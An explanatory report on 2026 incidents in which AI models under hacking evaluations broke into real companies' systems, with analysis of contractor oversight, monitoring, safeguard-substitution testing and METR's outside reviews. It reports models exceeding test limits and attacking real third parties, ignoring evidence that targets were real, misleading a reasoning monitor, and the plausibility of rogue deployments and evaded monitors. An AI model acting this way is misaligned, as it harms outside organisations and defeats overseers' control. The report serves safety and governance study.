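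Three other developers had similar cases with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Meta confirmed its own case the next day (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). People familiar with the matter said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

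The table also includes two tests that didn't involve Irregular, one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | When it went wrong | Who set up the environment | Assumption that failed | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Irregular | The model had no internet access | Anthropic searched old test records | About seven months for the January case, three for the April one |
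| Google | May | Irregular | The same | Irregular told developers in late July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI, outside test | Not stated | Irregular | The same, and the fictional name belonged to nobody | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular | The same | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI | Agents with internet access would leave outside systems alone | AISI's security monitoring | Three days at most |
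| OpenAI, internal test | July | OpenAI | The isolation would hold | OpenAI's security alert on 19 July | Eight days after the break-in began |

Each discovery in Irregular's environment depended on an earlier one. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later, found three incidents by the following day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

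In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. Its July search also missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR.

### A rare attack and a constant fault

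In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, or about 1 in 23,500, a model attacked a real organisation. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the post-mortem by the contractor Irregular, puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and adds that the attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run.

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records. A developer that reviewed a random 1% of these runs would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six incident runs. A 10% sample would raise the chance to about 47%, and the developer would have to review about 39% of the runs to reach 95%. It would still have to recognise the real attack among thousands of simulated ones, which Irregular describes as a hard monitoring problem because the test consists of suspicious activity.

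The open internet connection was far easier to find because it didn't depend on a model's behavior. Before the first run, someone could have tried to reach an outside website from the test machine, which a firm of thirty people can do as well as a large laboratory can.

The fictional company name was a smaller mistake. Irregular normally checks that nobody uses a name, but it missed a little-known domain. A check made when a test is designed also goes out of date, since people register new domains all the time. However, a different name would not have fixed the main fault. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three, and the shared name mattered in only one of them.

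### Whether outsourcing was the cause

OpenAI's July incident shows that a developer can lose control of a test even when no contractor is involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a difficult hacking evaluation on the company's own infrastructure got around the isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

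OpenAI could have known much earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how serious the earlier signs were, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Two teams at OpenAI had failed to pass on important information, much as Anthropic and Irregular had.

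Irregular's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI had tested its environment's isolation and the agents got past it. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, warns against treating the two failures as the same problem. Trying to reach a website from the test machine would have exposed Irregular's mistake but probably not OpenAI's weakness.

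In each failure, nobody was watching the affected runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

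Tasks that a model couldn't complete also contributed to both incidents. Some of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the simulated target. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

AISI's test is a useful comparison because an outside organisation ran it and deliberately connected the models to the internet. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. The assumption about the agents' behaviour still failed, and AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers within three days of the start, whereas Anthropic had taken months to notice its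 problem. AISI staff contained the activity about an hour after detection.

Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. So developers can make this kind of mistake without outsourcing. Outsourcing probably made the mistake harder to see, though, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular controlled the network.

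Outsourcing also spread the fault to four developers. Small firms that share a contractor to save money are exposed to the same mistakes, but they may learn of a mistake sooner, since the contractor can warn all of them once one client finds it. We can't tell from these incidents whether outsourced tests are riskier overall, because the four developers' cases with Irregular count as roughly one failure, which leaves three independent failures, and nobody has published comparable counts of outsourced and internal tests.

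### Who answers for the test environment

Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic wrote that both firms could have prevented its incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's position is the better one for a developer, because the developer decides to hand over a model without its usual safeguards. It should first see proof that the environment is sealed. Since the contractor controls the machines, it should produce that proof and repeat the check whenever the set-up changes.

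Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. A developer that sets such a deadline, perhaps because it is waiting to launch, leaves its contractor little time to check anything. The contract could set aside time for the checks and let the contractor refuse to start until they are done.

SC Media's commentary identifies another gap. Testing contracts usually set out the targets, excluded systems and stopping conditions for a particular engagement, on the assumption that the environment works as both sides think it does. If the contractor discovers a fault three months later, the client may be unable to tell whether its own tests ran on the faulty machines. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt". For a small firm, a page listing the software version, the network settings, the person who approved them and any later changes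 would probably be enough.

The contractor also has to decide whom to tell. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, and that questions of legal liability remained open. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, covered the company's post-mortem on 17 August. In the post-mortem, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google didn't confirm its case until 18 September. Unless Irregular added that sentence later, anyone who read the post-mortem in August had good reason to think the list of affected customers was complete.

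Irregular had told the developers privately in late July, so the fault may have been fixed during the seven weeks before Google's confirmation. The delay mattered more to other testers, who could have searched their own records sooner if they had known how many developers one mistake had affected. A contractor could publish a description of the fault within days without naming its clients or the victims.

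### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal cyber evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent months strengthening its security, but says this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

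It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and has resumed outside evaluations on that basis. OpenAI announced its own changes on 26 August. Some of these steps restore an objective that the old protocol failed to meet, while others only change a measure.

| Step | Who takes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed | Anthropic and its outside testers | Restores an objective: the model can't reach outsiders' systems |
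| Watch runs live and end those that go out of bounds | Anthropic and its outside testers | Restores an objective: someone notices in time |
| Extend monitoring of models' reasoning to all evaluations of capable models with tools | OpenAI | Restores the same objective |
| Set out who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can restart it | OpenAI | Restores an objective: someone has the authority to halt |
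| Move risky tests to stronger isolation | Anthropic and OpenAI | Changes a measure |
| Check that each task has a solution | Anthropic's outside testers | Changes a measure |
| Give the model instructions about the limits instead of describing the environment | Anthropic and its outside testers | Changes a measure |
| Recheck fictional names before each run | Irregular | Changes a measure |

A small contractor can take some of these steps cheaply. For example, Anthropic accepts a simple set of rules instead of a second AI model for live monitoring. A contractor could write a rule that ends the run whenever a machine contacts an address outside an approved list.

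The change in prompts is sensible and easy to make. If someone has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction. But Anthropic's later experiments suggest that wording can't replace isolation. When researchers reran parts of the incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

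Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. Anthropic doesn't allow access by default. For exceptions, it works with the tester to find out whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A contractor that can't do this should test offline, and the developer should allow a wider safety margin for what the test may have missed.

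OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, judges requests for internet access and reports incidents. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely. These plans address the handover between developer and contractor more directly than OpenAI's technical changes do, but they don't yet restore the test protocol's objective.

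### Early results and missing counts

Most of the public evidence on the new safeguards comes from replaying the incidents that prompted them. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have given an earlier warning is weaker than it looks, because the company improved them using what it had learned from the incident. A different failure would be a harder test, since a safeguard should do well on the case its designers studied.

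In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each still did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

The companies' accounts of the incidents can also change. In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. The research model that stopped on its own had looked like a sign of progress, but in most reruns it carried on. The open connection made the attacks possible, but the models' behaviour also made them more likely, so Constantin's view that the events are mainly about managing a supplier is too simple.

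METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes the access METR's researchers now have. Their findings could show whether Anthropic's explanation is correct.

Tests that go well rarely make the news, so a list of incidents exaggerates how often testing fails. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew about. But Anthropic's first search had seemed complete until METR's request for records exposed a set the search had missed. A contractor that wanted to show its tests were safe would have to publish how many it ran, how many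 it checked and how it checked them.

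## Outside reviews and tests of an adapted protocol

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI tested their new safeguards mainly by replaying what had gone wrong. A developer that has changed a protocol needs a test that could also show the change was a mistake, and preferably someone outside the company to check the result.

### A procedure for checking a change

Suppose a firm in Kenya offers a science tutor in English and Swahili, built on another company's model. Under the original protocol, a large AI model reads every answer before the user sees it. The firm wants to replace this checker with a small classifier, a program that sorts answers into safe and unsafe, which costs a tenth as much to run. It could check the change in seven steps:

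1. Name the reference and the objective. The reference is the large checker, with the settings its developer tested. The objective is to keep users from getting help with weapons.
2. List each change and the assumption it touches. For example, the classifier learned mostly from English text, and it sees one answer at a time instead of the whole conversation.
3. Set the largest acceptable loss of protection before anyone runs a test.
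4. Have the same people attack both versions, with the same tools and for the same time.
5. Rehearse the decision to halt.
6. Go on testing after the launch.
7. Write down in advance which result will make the firm go back to the large checker.

Listing the assumptions takes an afternoon and can spare the firm a pointless test. For example, a classifier that checks one answer at a time can't detect a user who splits a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones, and testing it with single questions would never reveal this. The firm would have to change the classifier to check whole conversations, then test it on those.

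The reference should stay the same through later changes, because small losses would otherwise add up, as they can under the EU's comparison with a safe reference model. The firm also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the reference. If the large checker stops only 70% of harmful requests in Swahili, a classifier that matches it passes the comparison but still isn't good enough.

### Why finding no significant difference is not enough

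Suppose the firm sends 200 harmful requests through each version. The large checker lets through four and the classifier lets through ten. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the firm could report that it found no significant difference. But the 95% upper limit on the drop in the share of harmful requests stopped is about 6 percentage points. With fewer requests, the same gap in rates would have been even less significant, so a firm that tests less can more easily report no difference.

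Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the substitute is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. The classifier passes only if the upper limit on its loss is below the loss the firm agreed to accept.

If both versions really stop 98% of harmful requests and the allowed loss is one percentage point, the number of independent requests needed for each version is

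n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 2,425

The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of passing a classifier that is one percentage point worse than the large checker, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good. If the large checker lets through 49 of its 2,425 requests, the classifier can let through at most 56 and still pass.

The number changes a great deal with the assumptions:

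| What changes | Requests for each version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,425 |
| The firm allows a loss of only half a point | about 9,700 |
| The classifier is really half a point worse | about 10,900 |
| The classifier is really half a point better | about 950 |
| The grader notices only 60% of failures | about 4,070 |
| The requests are groups of five rewordings, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group | about 7,300 |

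A firm can therefore run fewer tests by choosing a substitute slightly better than the original. One that is slightly worse, but still within the allowed loss, needs more than four times as many tests to approve. The weak grader raises the number of tests needed because it misses part of the loss. If it misses 40% of failures in both versions, a real loss of one point shows up as 0.6 points, and the firm has to test against that smaller figure.

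The firm can roughly halve the work by sending the same requests to both versions. If half of the requests that get past one version also get past the other, about 1,240 requests are enough, because only requests on which the versions differ add to the uncertainty.

Changing several safeguards at once makes it less likely that all of them will pass. Suppose a firm replaces four safeguards, and each replacement is as good as the original and has an 80% chance of passing its test. If the results are independent, the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The firm will be tempted to drop a failed test or repeat it until it passes, and either would undo the protection. It should instead plan for more requests from the start. Raising each safeguard's chance of passing to 95% takes about 4,240 requests per version and gives an 81% chance that all four pass.

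A one-point loss can also mean a large increase in failures. A filter that stops 97% of harmful requests instead of 98% lets through 50% more of them. If 1,000 people a year try to misuse the tutor, with one attempt each, 30 succeed instead of 20. A firm might accept that increase for advice on picking locks, but it would be hard to defend for help with a pandemic agent, where one success could be too many. Showing that the loss is within a much smaller limit soon takes more test requests than anyone can write. For such a subject, the firm should keep the original checker, or block the subject completely if its pupils can do without it.

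The firm has to settle all this before the test, because afterwards it will know how much loss it must allow for the classifier to pass. It can give an outsider a dated copy of its plan at no cost.

### The same effort against both versions

A weak attack can make two safeguards look equally good when they aren't. If the testers ask only blunt questions, both safeguards may stop every one, and the classifier will pass with a perfect score. To detect this problem, the firm can include a deliberately weakened checker in the test, such as one that ignores every third answer. If the testers can't tell that this checker is worse, their attack is too weak to be a useful test of the classifier.

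People who attack by trial and error also learn as they go. If they all start with the large checker, they will be more skilled when they reach the classifier, making it look worse than it is. Half of them should start with each version, and none should know which version they are attacking. Their attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once will work again, so the firm can't count 2,425 attempts by three people as 2,425 independent requests. The firm could use a fixed list of requests for the statistical comparison and have the attackers look for weaknesses that the list doesn't cover.

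Published tests of company safeguards can involve different amounts of effort. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in which outsiders tried to defeat the software that a company uses to watch its own AI agents. Each lasted three weeks. One METR employee did the Anthropic test, while a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the OpenAI test. The testers found several new weaknesses at each company. But the OpenAI test took about twice as much labour, and each test covered a different system, so nobody can use the number of weaknesses found to rank the two companies.

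### How small developers could afford it

Cartagena and Teixeira's 17,500 runs cost about $120, which suggests that running the tests is cheap. Most of the money goes to writing good requests and judging the answers. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to write and check one request, 2,425 requests take about 808 hours, or five months of full-time work. Twelve firms sharing those requests would each pay for about 67 hours.

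A shared list of test requests is less useful once developers can train on it. A classifier trained on the requests will block them all but may miss the same questions in other words. The firms could have an outside evaluator keep the list, run the tests and replace some of the requests each year. A single evaluator would also count failures the same way for every firm, whereas English hospitals counted infections in different ways.

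A pooled evaluator could also solve the problem of access to the large checker. The Kenyan firm may be unable to use the checker because another company owns it and doesn't want to show strangers how it fails. That company could let the evaluator test the checker once and store its answer to each request in confidence, so that each small firm would pay only for the test of its own version.

The main risk is that the evaluator's mistakes would affect all twelve firms, as Irregular's open internet connection affected four developers. The firms could have a different organisation repeat a tenth of the tests. The evaluator would also need someone who knows each language and local law, so firms in the same region make better partners than firms that are merely the same size.

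### Rehearsing the halt and going back

Tests of a filter don't show whether anyone would switch the product off. The firm can find out with a drill in which an outsider gives it an invented test result above the threshold on a Friday evening and measures how long the tutor stays online. The person who most wants to keep selling should take part, since a real halt would have to overcome that person's objections. Even ten successful drills would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Drills are therefore better for finding particular faults, such as a password that only one employee knows, than for estimating how often a halt would fail.

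Suppose that after the launch, the firm sends 500 new harmful requests through the classifier each month and returns to the large checker if 17 or more get through. If the classifier still stops 98%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every three years. If the failure rate has doubled to 4%, the rule has a 78% chance of catching the problem in the first month and a 95% chance within two.

The rule is useful only if the firm can still go back to the large checker, so the firm has to keep it working or at least keep the contract for it. An open-weight developer can't reverse a wrong decision, so it should allow a smaller loss from the start.

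### METR's report on four companies

Outside reviewers have not yet published a full check of this kind on an adapted protocol. METR came closest in 2026, because it tested safety claims using access that the public doesn't have.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR then studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' monitoring would stop them. It used six benchmarks, reports of past incidents, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

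METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Its summary doesn't list what the companies withheld.

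The reassuring part of METR's conclusion depends on what the companies can do as well as on their models. A firm of thirty people that runs an equally capable model may have nobody who could carry out an active investigation, so it can't assume the conclusion applies to it.

The test of Anthropic's monitoring has a similar limit. The METR researcher who took the place of an AI agent disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort over three weeks. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and a company can similarly read most of a model's reasoning. METR therefore thinks the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. A firm that uses another company's model through an online service may see only the final answers. If it copies the monitoring without access to the reasoning, its monitors will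 have the same weaknesses that the researcher exploited.

METR also argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at its release. Regular assessments would suit small developers that change their instructions, tools and filters far more often than they change their base model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for that review. Three reviews from 2026 show how METR's access and the results have changed. In the table, "automated research" means AI doing research and development to improve AI or other technology.

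| Review | Access | METR's conclusion | What the public couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report without redactions, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak | Five passages of Anthropic's report |
| May: automated research with Opus 4.6 | A private supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the evidence inadequate | Much of the underlying evidence, though nothing in METR's review |
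| November: automated research with the models of 15 July | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low; thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In the reviews of March and May, METR graded the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement separately for each main claim, so it could accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. A reviewer of an adapted protocol could do the same, since a small firm's substitute may be good even if its first justification is poor.

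METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the May review, is the most useful for a developer with little money, because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which any firm could run. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was a chance of less than 50% within three months. People who put the chance at 45% and at one in a thousand would have ticked the same box, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low, however many people answered.

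Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to those five to clarify their answers, but didn't question those whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered. METR (2026) objected to counting that missing answer as a "no". It recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", using neutral wording and surveying a larger sample. A firm of thirty could improve the wording at no cost, but it would need to survey outsiders as well as its own staff to get a larger sample.

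METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), also says METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. A reviewer who has to decide before a release doesn't have evidence from public use. For an open-weight model, that evidence arrives only after the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

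The March review also found that Anthropic had too little evidence about whether its model recognised tests. METR expected that a model could tell some of the scenarios were artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. An equivalence check can have the same problem. If both versions of an agent recognise the test, they will behave equally well, and comparing them will reveal little about how either behaves in use.

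### What more access changed

METR's November review had far better access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

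An early warning threshold should take effect while people are still unsure whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) doesn't claim that the models had certainly crossed the early warning threshold, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's own team. But if an outsider with good data thinks a model may have crossed such a threshold, it is safer to act as if it had.

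The public has to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could teach other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

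That is a good reason to hide how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a weaker reason for the company alone to decide what to hide, particularly in the month when it planned to sell shares to the public. A second evaluator or a public official could read the full text and confirm that it supports the published conclusion. This is less of a problem for small developers, because a record of an equivalence check reveals little. A firm can publish the allowed loss, the number of requests and the number of failures without publishing the dangerous requests themselves.

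### Who lets the evaluators in, and who pays them

Until recently, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing its reviews. It had a general veto over the May review, and METR said then that it wanted to limit such rights to redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were still subject to a veto in October when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact for either review. But reviewers who know that a company can block their report may write a gentler one, and outsiders would not notice.

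Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

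A month before these terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

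The November review is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR published unwelcome findings just before Anthropic's share sale. The point about authority still stands, since METR can report that a model has probably crossed a threshold but can't make Anthropic act on it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Anthropic also chose to grant the better access. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it.

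CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Assigning six people to each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 54, so METR couldn't do for all of them what it now does for Anthropic, and it would have nobody left for small firms.

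Other evaluators have different sources of money. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will test its safeguards. Yet in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and rules out their holding Anthropic shares. An evaluator that depends on its client for its next contract has a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it wants pooled or government funding in the long term and says it is paying now because the work is urgent.

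Small developers would probably have to pay an evaluator themselves, because donors are more interested in the leading laboratories. A pool helps here too, because if twelve firms pay into one fund several years in advance, no single firm can punish the evaluator for a bad result.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors. In October it dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks.

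Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an evaluator can't do its work if employees fear being fired for an honest answer. The contract with the evaluator could settle most of this in advance by listing the subjects any employee may discuss and giving the evaluator the right to interview staff without a manager present. These terms matter even more in a small firm, where everyone would know which of its two biologists had talked.

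### Audit laws and a standards body

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. State laws go further, and Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass even after lowering its objectives.

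In September, California's governor signed two bills on "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One sets up a framework for them and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, would use such organisations nationally.

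The idea comes from Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped to draft the federal bill. Under its proposal, the government licenses the organisations. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight they would come to depend on the large laboratories for income and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps prevent this only if the government can revoke it, so someone has to check the auditors by repeating a few of their tests and comparing the results. A registry could record which languages, release methods and types of model each auditor is competent to test. A small open-weight developer could then find an auditor whose experience goes beyond reviewing a large company's documents.

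Hassabis's proposed American standards body would exempt start-ups, which would spare them the cost of compulsory tests but could also deny them what they most lack, such as requests written by specialists and results for a reference safeguard. The body would need both for its own tests, so it could lend them to exempt firms through licensed evaluators at little extra cost. It would also have to decide who sets the allowed loss. A firm that has already paid for a cheaper safeguard shouldn't choose the figure alone, and an official in one country can't easily judge what loss is acceptable for users in another.
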